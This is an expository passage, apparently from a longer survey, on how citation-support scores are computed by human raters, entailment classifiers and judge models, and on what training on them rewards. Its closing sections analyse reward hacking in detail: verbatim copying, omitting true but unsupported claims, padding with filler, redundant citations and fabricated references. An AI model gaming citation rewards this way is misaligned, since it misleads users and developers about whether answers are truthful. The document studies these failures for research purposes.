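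Debate would probably help with outdated pages and one-sided selections, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made judging support attractive. Raters would have to decide which of two sources is better, and they may disagree. The opponent also needs a source to cite, and there may be no page that denies a claim like the Red Bull slogan.

### Whether readers check

The argument that readers can judge sources for themselves depends on how often they open those sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. Some participants saw answers with one or five numbered citations and could hover over a number to see the web address. They hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Hovering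 showed only the address, so the share who read the page was presumably smaller.

Ouyang and Narechania found similar behaviour among 12 students who used the nine chatbots. The students hovered over references most often with ChatGPT, at about 22%, and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, but they had been asked to evaluate the answers' accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual.

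People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 regular users of AI in the United States, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though not always. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. The two findings are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in ten still verifies answers some of the time.

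Nakano and colleagues had warned that citations make answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on those answers too much. Ding and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for the first claim, since participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations than to answers without them. Participants trusted random citations less than relevant ones, and after checking a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without a citation.

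In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Adding reference links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants with links clicked more and spent longer on the results, but they still didn't trust the bad links less. The experiment varied the links but not the truth of the answers, so it shows that people give credit for a useless citation, as in answer C, but not that citations make them believe false claims.

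Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested that directly and got a more encouraging result. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot, varying whether the answers were correct, included an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made people more confident in their final answers, but led them to rely more on correct answers from the chatbot and less on incorrect ones.

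Warren and colleagues also varied whether answers were correct, in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One false answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Participants rated correct answers only slightly higher for accuracy than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5). Compared with no label, source labels had little effect on these ratings, and the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

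Sources may have helped Kim and colleagues' participants but not these because these participants saw screenshots and couldn't click the links. Seeing a source without opening it doesn't reveal a mistake. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that they were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its sources contained helpful information. The benefit therefore probably comes from pages that contradict the answer. For example, somebody who reads that Saturn has 274 moons might click through to a page that lists 293 (answer D).

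A system trained well for support would rarely produce such an answer, because raters would already have rejected it. Its remaining mistakes would mostly be B answers, where the cited page contains the same error. None of these experiments was designed to test that case. In Warren and colleagues' survey, the most common way of checking was to look up additional information online, which is much more likely to expose a B answer than opening the citation is.

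## How entailment scoring replaced the rater, and what it leaves out

Paying people to rate every answer is too slow and expensive for most training. Bohnet and colleagues needed five raters for each of 1,000 answers just to evaluate one system, and training can require many times more ratings. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams had to collect tens of thousands of comparisons even to train their reward models. The AIS standard made a cheaper option possible by reducing most of the rater's job to deciding whether a text supports a statement. Researchers had already been training models on nearly the same task for years.

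### The classifier behind AutoAIS

Entailment scoring checks citations with a model that does natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In AutoAIS, the version that Bohnet and colleagues used, the premise is the cited paragraph and the hypothesis is the question together with its answer. The question has to be included because a short answer such as "274" doesn't claim anything by itself.

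The classifier is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on six public collections of labelled text pairs, including FEVER, which also supplied training pairs for GopherCite. AutoAIS uses the probability the classifier gives to the "entailed" label as its score, and counts an answer as attributed if the score is at least 0.5.

With NASA's page as the premise, answer B (274 moons) should score close to 1 and answer C (293 moons) close to 0, matching an AIS rater's verdicts.

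### Accurate on average, less so on single answers

Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human AIS ratings across a range of question-answering systems. The systems' AutoAIS scores had a linear correlation of 0.96 with their human scores, while scores from matching answers against a stored list had a correlation of only 0.45. For the best basic system, AutoAIS approved 66.3% of answers and the human raters approved 65.5%.

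On individual answers, the correlation was "much lower and more variable", and Bohnet and colleagues advise against reading too much into a single score. A classifier can still score a whole system accurately if its errors cancel out. Suppose raters approve 600 of 1,000 answers, and the classifier wrongly rejects 80 of those and wrongly accepts 80 of the others. It also approves 600, so the system's score is exactly right even though 160 verdicts are wrong.

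Training can't rely on errors cancelling out, because it uses each answer's own score. If the classifier overrates an unsupported answer during rejection sampling, that answer enters the fine-tuning set, and underrating an answer to another question doesn't remove it. In reinforcement learning, purely random errors mostly add noise, but training can amplify any error that follows a pattern the model can learn.

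Bohnet and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they used AutoAIS to choose among 50 retrieved passages. This raised the share of answers that human raters approved from 65.5% to 71.4% for their best system, but raters judged the chosen passages less favorably than the AutoAIS scores would have predicted. The team therefore reported no AutoAIS results for systems that used it as a component, and encouraged others to keep its use in systems separate from its use in evaluation. They still suggested it as a possible, though noisy, training signal.

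### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, extended entailment scoring to longer answers with several citations per sentence. Their benchmark, ALCE, uses the same kind of T5 classifier. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the classifier finds that the passages P entail the sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C:

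recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c in that set is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations. Suppose passage 1 gives the number of Saturn's known moons as 293, passage 2 names Titan as the largest, and passage 3 describes the rings.

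| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn has 293 known moons, and Titan is the largest. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Titan is bigger than the planet Mercury. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It has a thick atmosphere. | None | 0 | – |

Passages 1 and 2 together entail the first sentence, and removing either one breaks the entailment, so both count as relevant. Passage 3 adds nothing. The answer's citation recall is 1/3, and its precision is 2/4.

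Entailment scoring gives a true sentence zero if no cited passage supports it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists two limitations of entailment-based citation metrics: they treat each cited sentence as a single claim, and they cannot assess claims without citations. The first limitation means that a sentence with four well-supported facts and one unsupported detail gets the same zero as a sentence that is entirely made up.

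Partial support also causes problems for precision. If passage 3 also named Titan as the largest moon, it would support half of the first sentence, and a reader might find the extra source useful. Under the formula, the passage would still count as irrelevant because passages 1 and 2 are enough without it. Gao and colleagues' human raters could mark a citation as partially supporting a sentence and give it credit. The team tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support automatically, but the results were poor.

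The classifier agreed with the human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. It caught 82.3% of the sentences that raters considered insufficiently supported. Raters accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant, which Gao and colleagues attribute to partial support.

The 17.7% miss rate on unsupported sentences matters more when a developer uses the classifier to pick the best of several drafts. If all 16 drafts of a one-sentence answer are unsupported, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.823¹⁶, or about 96%. Drafts of the same answer resemble each other, so the classifier's errors on them probably overlap and the real chance is lower. But even with only four independent drafts, the chance would be 54%.

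Gao and colleagues tried choosing the answer with the highest citation recall from four ChatGPT answers. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, recall rose by 8.6 percentage points according to the classifier but only 4.6 points according to human raters. On ELI5, it rose by 10.2 and 8.9 points respectively. Selection improved the citations on both datasets, but almost half of the gain the classifier measured on ASQA was absent from the human ratings.

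### Language models as citation judges

Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model with written instructions instead of a specialized classifier. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a statement and a cited passage, but not the user's question. They borrowed the AIS test for their instructions, which suggest considering whether the statement would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. GPT-4o then rated the support as full, partial or none.

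GPT-4o and human judges chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 pairs. On another set of pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%, though some of them may have deferred to the model. As with AutoAIS, the averages agreed better than the individual labels, and GPT-4o and people ranked the competing systems similarly. GPT-4o was more lenient, labeling 18% of the 6,742 pairs as unsupported, compared with 35% for people.

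When another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges from scratch, they sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. In the rest, they chose a third label. Some of the original judges had missed information in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had chosen "full support" when the passage contained no support, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges were relying on memory.

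Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, looked more closely at partial support. They generated 161,000 test and training examples from a database of linked facts, removing or altering some of the facts before ChatGPT turned them into citations. Among models without fine-tuning, GPT-4 was best at recognizing partial support, but even with examples in its instructions its F1 score was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for full support. (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Judges often mistook partial support for full support, and shared keywords misled them. For instance, they would accept a passage about a video game's designer as support for a claim about its soundtrack.

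Fine-tuning on the generated examples raised most models above 0.9 on similar examples, so these weaknesses are at least partly fixable. Hu and colleagues also relabelled 215 ALCE samples by hand and found that the T5 classifier scored only 0.54 overall. Their samples and labels differed from those behind Gao and colleagues' 85.1%, which probably explains part of the gap, but neither figure will necessarily hold for new data.

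More recent judges have done well in several small comparisons. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Qwen3-80B gave the same verdict as people on 81% of 200 statements. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model, agreed with two annotators on 91% and 89% of 70 clinical claims with quotations. The annotators agreed with each other on 91%, so there was little room for a better judge to score higher.

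*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reports less favourable results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items from four datasets that already had human labels. They matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on the short answers from Bohnet and colleagues' work, but only 58% and 63% of the time on ExpertQA, which has questions from specialists in many fields. With 40 items per dataset, the margins of error are wide, but not wide enough to explain the difference. When Opus 4.8 gave scores instead of labels, the chance that a supported item outscored an unsupported one ranged from 73% to 92%, depending on the dataset. Specialized scorers, including entailment classifiers, fell to chance level on some datasets.

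For training, this ability to rank single items matters more than a correlation across systems. *CiteEval* (2025) reports related results for GPT-4o, whose citation ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73 for individual statements and 0.67 for whole responses. Both are far below the 0.96 correlation that made AutoAIS look dependable.

Judges differ in how strict they are. In the audit of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. In the clinical comparison, the judge was stricter than the annotators in every disagreement. It isn't obvious which threshold is right, but the choice affects how far a model can overstate what its sources say before it loses reward.

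*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging several judges' thresholds still provides no independent standard. For example, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 with each other, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.47 with the human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically distinguishable difference between cheap and expensive judges on factual support. Using cheaper judges would reduce training costs, but the labels used as the standard came from a council of six language models, so the result may only show that the cheaper judges share the council's biases.

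### When the judge's memory gets into the verdict

A judge model learns many facts during training, and they can affect its verdict even when its instructions mention only the passage. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls this attestation bias. In one experiment, the researchers replaced each premise with a random one that did not imply the hypothesis, so "entailed" was never the right answer. Models still gave that answer more often when they had separately labelled the hypothesis as true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also describes the bias as severe.

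Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested a similar conflict with reference answers instead of citations. They replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and told the judge to grade by the replacement. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge would have answered anyway, which is good evidence that the judge's memory caused it.

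Larger models were not reliably better at this, but some newer ones were. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost up to 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The best recent judges may have largely overcome the problem for short answers. Checking a claim against a long passage is harder, and Lee and colleagues did not test it.

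*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to citation checking. A model judged a claim against a set of sentences and named the ones it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again. If the verdict depended on them, the model should then have answered that there wasn't enough information, but models often kept their verdict. One Llama model with eight billion parameters still said the evidence supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, citing a different sentence that didn't show it.

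Some of these repeated verdicts may be legitimate, because the remaining sentences can contain further evidence. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and teaching it to abstain when the evidence was missing.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), judges rated how faithfully texts reflected data that was sometimes deliberately false. On a five-point scale, texts based on false data scored lower than those based on true data by 0.049 points with Kimi as the judge and by 0.177 points with DeepSeek.

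A judge with this bias would score C answers too high, because their claims are true, and B answers too low, because their claims are false. If its knowledge were perfect, the support score would partly measure truth. But a judge whose training data ended in 2024 would probably have learned that Saturn has 146 moons. The bias would then lower the scores of answers that gave 274 or 293, and raise the score of an answer that gave 146 with a useless link. A judge trained on much the same text as the answering model could also have learned the same errors, and would then approve some of the falsehoods that the answering model is most likely to write.

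### Did automation narrow the target?

The table below shows what could influence each kind of judge. The last column assumes instructions like those of Thakur and colleagues. Developers can also ask a judge model about usefulness, sources or anything else.

| Possible influence | WebGPT rater | GopherCite rater | AIS rater | Entailment classifier | Present-day judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
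| Fit to the question | Yes | Yes | No | Partly in AutoAIS, no in ALCE | No |
| Own knowledge that the claim is false | Perhaps, in the overall verdict | Yes, by instruction | No, by instruction | Not intended | Not intended, but can leak in |
| Trust in the source | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Common knowledge | Yes, in place of a citation | No | Only for understanding the source | Only for understanding the source | Not intended, but can leak in |
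| Usefulness | Yes | Yes, when choosing between answers | No | No | No |
| The source's date | Perhaps, as part of trust | Only if the title or quotation shows it | Only if the passage shows it | Only if the passage shows it | Only if the passage shows it |

Most of the narrowing in what gets judged happened before the entailment classifier replaced the AIS rater. It happened between the GopherCite rater and the AIS rater, both of whom are people. The AIS rater no longer judges whether an answer fits the question or is useful, and is no longer told to reject known falsehoods. GopherCite had already dropped trust in the source as a criterion.

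Replacing the AIS rater with the classifier removed one more criterion, the separate check that a reader can interpret the answer. Otherwise the classifier does the same task as the rater but makes more mistakes, especially when a source only partly supports the answer. So most of the narrowing comes from the definition of attribution, while automation mainly made the verdicts less reliable and far cheaper.

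The early raters also contributed less to factual correctness than one might assume. None of the five judges can reliably notice an outdated source. Ratings of usefulness were a poor guide to correctness too. When Gao and colleagues asked people how helpful the answers from three systems were, the average ratings on ASQA all fell between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5. Yet answers from one of those systems, Vicuna-13B, contained only 31.9% of the correct short answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT.

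Gao and colleagues considered human ratings of usefulness too difficult to automate, so in ALCE they instead used a separate correctness score that compares each answer with reference answers. The raters whose choices trained WebGPT and GopherCite had no reference answers to consult, so ALCE as a whole checks truth more directly than those comparisons did, although its Wikipedia passages date from December 2018.

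The separate score exposes a simple way to cheat. A program that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result gets 98.7% citation recall on ASQA, but includes only 18.9% of the correct short answers. ChatGPT shows the opposite pattern on ELI5 when it answers from memory and another program adds citations afterwards. Its answers cover 18.6% of the reference claims, up from 12.0% when it reads retrieved passages first, but citation recall falls from 51.1% to 15.5%.

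When Gao and colleagues chose the best of four ChatGPT answers by citation recall, the citations improved but correctness barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2% on ASQA and from 12.0% to 11.4% on ELI5. These results give little reason to expect that rewarding citation recall alone would make answers more truthful, although they write that citation recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer".

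## What training on citation scores rewards

Gao and colleagues used citation recall to choose among answers ChatGPT had already written, without changing ChatGPT itself. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of score to train a model. Their experiment is small by current standards, but they also trained models on correctness alone and on citation quality alone, and tested their models for factuality, which they had not rewarded.

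### Three scores become three rewards

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on ChatGPT's cited answers. They then trained it with three rewards taken from the ALCE benchmark, each with a weight of 0.2.

| Reward | Unit | +0.2 if | −0.2 if | Where it goes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Each key fact on the dataset's list | The answer contains it | The answer lacks it | End of the whole answer |
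| Citation recall | Each sentence | The cited passages entail it | They don't, or there are none | Last token of the sentence |
| Citation precision | Each citation | It helps to support the sentence | It doesn't | Closing bracket of the citation |

The key facts depend on the dataset. In ASQA they are short phrases, and a program searches the answer for them word for word. QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of names, works the same way, except that five correct names are enough to avoid any penalty. ELI5 has only long answers written by people, so Huang and colleagues had an older OpenAI model extract three claims from each, and an entailment classifier checks whether the new answer implies them.

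The last column of the table matters for reinforcement learning because a reward given only at the end of an answer doesn't show which sentence earned it. Placing each reward next to the text it concerns gives much more specific feedback. Huang and colleagues also trained versions with a single total reward at the end, and these did worse on nearly every measure.

In the three-sentence answer about Saturn that illustrated ALCE's formulas, the cited passages support only the first sentence, and two of the four citations help. If the key facts are "293" and "Titan", the correctness reward is 0.4. The sentence rewards sum to 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2 and the citation rewards sum to 0, so the total is 0.2.

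If the model stops after its first sentence, the total rises to 0.8. This omits two true sentences, on Titan's size and atmosphere, that the retrieved passages don't support. Omitting them doesn't lower the correctness reward because those facts aren't on the list. False statements don't lower it either, since it depends only on whether the listed facts appear.

In the main version of the experiment, rejection sampling works sentence by sentence. The program keeps eight partial answers, has the model write two next sentences for each, and keeps the eight versions with the highest total reward. It stops after at most five sentences (ten list items for QAMPARI), and the model trains on the selected answers. For reinforcement learning, the model writes four answers per question and receives the rewards at the positions in the table, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

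Training with both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning raised citation recall on ELI5 from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%, while the share of key facts covered fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.5%. On ASQA, all three measures improved, with coverage rising from 35.6% to 40.1%. Rejection sampling used the same entailment classifier as the final evaluation, so some of the gains in citation quality may be specific to that classifier. Reinforcement learning used a smaller classifier to save time.

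### Training on half of the reward

Huang and colleagues trained separate models on each dataset with rejection sampling to see what each part of the reward does. They used all three rewards, the correctness reward alone, or the two citation rewards alone. The table also includes the model before this training. All figures except length are percentages.

| Dataset | Reward | Key facts covered | Citation recall | Citation precision | Length (tokens) |
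|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Before training | 34.8 | 69.3 | 62.2 | – |
| | All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 51 |
| | Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 56 |
| | Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 56 |
| QAMPARI | Before training | 17.7 | 16.1 | 17.9 | – |
| | All three | 17.5 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 11 |
| | Correctness only | 23.1 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15 |
| | Citations only | 12.6 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 11 |
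| ELI5 | Before training | 12.8 | 49.4 | 43.7 | – |
| | All three | 11.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 83 |
| | Correctness only | 13.6 | 41.1 | 43.4 | 88 |
| | Citations only | 11.2 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 84 |

Training on correctness alone gave the best coverage on every dataset and the worst citation recall. On ASQA, citation recall fell by 20 points while citation precision rose, probably because the model left many sentences uncited, which lowers recall but not precision. Its answers were also longer, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a way to cover more of the listed facts. The longer answers were less accurate on QAMPARI, where 18.1% of the names listed were right, compared with 20.7% under the full reward.

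Training on citations alone gave the best citation scores on ASQA and ELI5, but lower coverage than the full reward on every dataset. The coverage gap was only half a point on ASQA, which is probably within the noise, but nearly five points on QAMPARI.

Compared with the model before training, though, rewarding citations alone raised coverage by five points on ASQA but lowered it by five points on QAMPARI and 1.6 on ELI5. Retrieval may explain the difference. The five retrieved passages contained about 58% of the key facts for ASQA, 21% for QAMPARI and 9% for ELI5, and a model that sticks to its passages would tend to leave out whatever facts they lack. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways. If it is right, rewarding citation support improves correctness only when the search has already found the right pages.

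### Better citations, same factuality

Coverage of a stored list is a narrow measure of truth, because an answer can include every listed fact and still be full of mistakes. Huang and colleagues ran a broader test on 2,169 ExpertQA questions that they had kept out of training. They measured support with AutoAIS and factuality with FActScore, an automatic estimate of the share of an answer's claims that are factual.

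| Model | Sentences supported | Claims factual | Total sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B with two examples | 19.6% | 82.8% | 10,053 |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 51.3% | 83.5% | 7,293 |
| + reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 83.9% | 7,322 |
| + rejection sampling | 63.5% | 83.9% | 7,450 |
| + both | 66.1% | 83.8% | 6,256 |
| ChatGPT with two examples | 57.0% | 85.8% | 8,145 |

Together, the citation and correctness rewards raised support by almost 15 percentage points and factuality by 0.3 points. Compared with the original LLaMA, support was more than 46 points higher and factuality one point higher. Coverage of the key facts in the experts' answers stayed at about 15%, compared with 19% for ChatGPT.

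Huang and colleagues reasonably describe the factual precision of their trained models as high, but it was just as high before they trained with rewards. The model still had room to improve, since about one claim in six was not factual. FActScore makes errors and could have missed a modest improvement, but it should have shown one close to the size of the gain in support.

The last column of the table is a reason to check whether the model improved its percentage by leaving out sentences it couldn't support. Rejection sampling doesn't seem to have had this effect. Multiplying the percentages by the sentence counts gives roughly 990 more supported sentences than before and 830 fewer unsupported ones, in slightly longer answers. Adding reinforcement learning then removed about 600 supported sentences and 600 unsupported ones. Cutting equal numbers of both raises the percentage because most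 sentences were already supported, so the increase isn't a sign that the model had learned to be selective.

The fully trained model also still cited irrelevant pages. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 of its answers and found that 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages and 32% were redundant or irrelevant citations. When somebody asked what spin is in quantum mechanics, the retrieved passages were mostly lists of questions from a physics forum. The model correctly explained from memory that spin is a particle's intrinsic angular momentum and can be up or down, then cited two passages that don't mention spin states. It gave this type C answer even though it had lost reward for such citations throughout its training.

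### Citation rewards in research agents

More recently, researchers have trained research agents, which run several searches and write long reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with eight billion parameters mainly on a rubric reward, the weighted share of listed criteria that a judge model marks as met. They added smaller rewards for formatting, searching and citations.

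The citation reward starts by splitting the report into claims. For a claim with citations, a judge model reads the cited snippets and gives a recall score r of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. It also gives a precision score p of 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. For a claim without citations, p is 1, and the judge decides whether the claim needed one. If it did, r is 0, and otherwise r is 1. The two scores combine as follows:

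F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format

If r and p are both 0, F1 is 0. The format score is the share of citations that point to a snippet the agent retrieved, so an invented reference lowers it. A report whose citations are all real but support nothing still gets at least 0.4.

| Claim | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partially supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
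| Relevant citation, no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No citation, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No citation, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this design and gave the citation reward a weight of 0.2 in the total reward and the rubric 0.5. Only 60% of the citation reward depends on the content of the citations, so that content determines at most 12% of the total reward.

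Under their judge's definitions, a statement is fully supported if most of it comes from the snippet and "statement and snippet parts are almost identical." It is partially supported if more than half is supported but "a small portion is not mentioned or contradicts the snippet." A sentence that gets several facts about Saturn right but contradicts its source on the number of moons could count as partially supported and earn two thirds of the available F1, while it would get nothing under ALCE's entailment test.

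Neither citation reward checks whether the source is right. DeepRubric's rubric comes closer, because its factual criteria are based on documents that the judge can compare with the report. Zhu and colleagues tested these criteria on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each with plausible falsehoods. The original report scored higher than the altered version 93.9% of the time with these rubrics, compared with 86.8% with rubrics that a model had written from the question and some search results. This is strong evidence that the rubric can penalize factual errors, but only when they conflict with its documents. Some of those documents come from a December 2018 Wikipedia dump, so an outdated fact can satisfy a criterion.

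A citation reward can measure something other than whether a source supports a claim. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from scientific papers, hid a citation in each, and rewarded a model for finding the work the author had cited. Training on 350 such passages raised its success rate from 49.4% to 59.8%. Because the reward depended on matching the author's choice, the model got nothing for finding a different paper that supported the passage equally well, and full marks for finding a poor source the author had cited.

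### DR Tulu with and without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues tested their citation reward by splitting one training run into two at step 650. Both runs continued to step 1,300 with the same settings, except that only one kept the reward.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
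| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The average was slightly better without the citation reward. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from the rubric, and their main run used the citation reward for only its first 650 steps. The ScholarQA-CS2 result is the most interesting because that benchmark includes citation precision and recall in its score. If the agent had started citing badly as soon as the reward was removed, this score should have fallen.

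However, the agent had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and both branches started with whatever it had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could do without the reward later on, but does not show that it never needed it. The 0.6-point gap is also small. Switching the web browser used during evaluation moved the average by 0.5 points, and each branch was run only once.

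The comparison is even weaker evidence about factual correctness. These benchmarks combine coverage of important points with qualities such as depth, readability and relevance, and an answer could improve on one of these while becoming less accurate. One branch might have made more false claims than the other without any visible effect on the average.

Some of the other DR Tulu results measure answers and citations separately. On ScholarQA-CS2, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. Shao and colleagues also tested an early version, after 1,000 steps, on three sets of short factual questions. Its average accuracy was 61.3%, up from 58.0% before reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from questions that require browsing websites. On SimpleQA, a set of short fact-seeking questions, accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 75.9%.

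Zhu and colleagues report in a table that citation precision had already reached 90.6% at 1,000 steps, so citations had improved greatly by the time of the short-answer test, while accuracy had improved a little. This resembles the ExpertQA result, but here training used several rewards at once, and citations and accuracy were measured on different questions.

Shao and colleagues also built 47 questions about disease-causing genetic variants, with facts supplied by medical experts. They scored separately whether a report contained those facts and whether its sources supported its cited claims. DR Tulu was competitive with the proprietary systems on support, but the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini more often had the right final answer, so an agent's rank for support did not reliably predict its rank for correctness. These systems also differ in size and underlying knowledge, so the comparison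 can't show what effect the citation reward had.

### How to raise the score without a better answer

The easiest way to write a supported claim is to copy the source. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying to maximize citation precision as an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the developers wanted. Their system generates new rubric criteria during training by comparing the agent's recent reports, so it can add one that penalizes copying. They don't report how common the copying was. Huang and colleagues also noticed that their models' answers became more extractive, or closer to the wording of the passages.

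Copying can be useful. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained models to copy out supporting quotations before writing an answer. This should reduce misreadings, the most common citation error in the LLaMA experiment. But a copied sentence repeats any mistakes in its source, and this training did nothing to catch them. The developers filtered the training answers for informativeness and support, but not for truth, leaving nearly 8,000. A judge that describes full support as near-identical wording will also tend to favour copying over a good summary.

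Training on citation scores can also teach a model to favor statements that are easy to cite. The QAMPARI results fit this prediction. With only the citation rewards, the model's lists were about as long as with all three rewards but contained fewer correct names. The citation rewards did not favor names that answered the question over other names that a passage supported.

Leaving out true statements is harder to detect, because the missing sentences don't appear in the answer. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, dropping two true sentences about Titan raised the reward from 0.2 to 0.8. DR Tulu's formula also rewards omission, since an uncited factual claim scores 0 and lowers the average. But the ExpertQA sentence counts don't show selective omission, so for now it is mostly a prediction.

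DR Tulu's formula would also reward sentences with little content. An introduction or a transition needs no citation and gets an F1 of 1, the same as a carefully sourced fact. An answer of "I don't know" would presumably get 0.6 from the citation reward, more than a report full of real but unsupportive citations. Neither DR Tulu nor DeepRubric trains on this reward alone, and an empty report would score poorly on the rubric, so the risk is more that an agent pads an otherwise decent report with sentences that need no citation.

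Adding extra citations is another easy way to raise the score. ALCE penalizes a citation that adds nothing, but in the DR Tulu formula the judge sees all the snippets for a claim joined together, so one good snippet can hide several useless ones. DeepRubric goes further and gives a small bonus for using up to six different sources and spreading them through the report. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on correct answers and citation quality, and added a redundancy penalty to keep it from citing every document it retrieved. They did not measure how often it would have done so without the penalty.

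The best evidence about citation quantity comes from models that cite from memory. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models 900 questions about law, science and medicine and checked whether the works they cited existed. Models that had gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning fabricated citations far more often than their base versions, and asking for sources made the difference much larger. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works were real. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

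Training with such a scorer would reward fabrication. Naboulsi considers whether fake citations are reward hacking and concludes "possibly, but not proven," because the models may have just been following the instruction to give sources. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing how the citations change. The rewards in DR Tulu and DeepRubric check that a cited snippet exists, so they should discourage this kind of fabrication.

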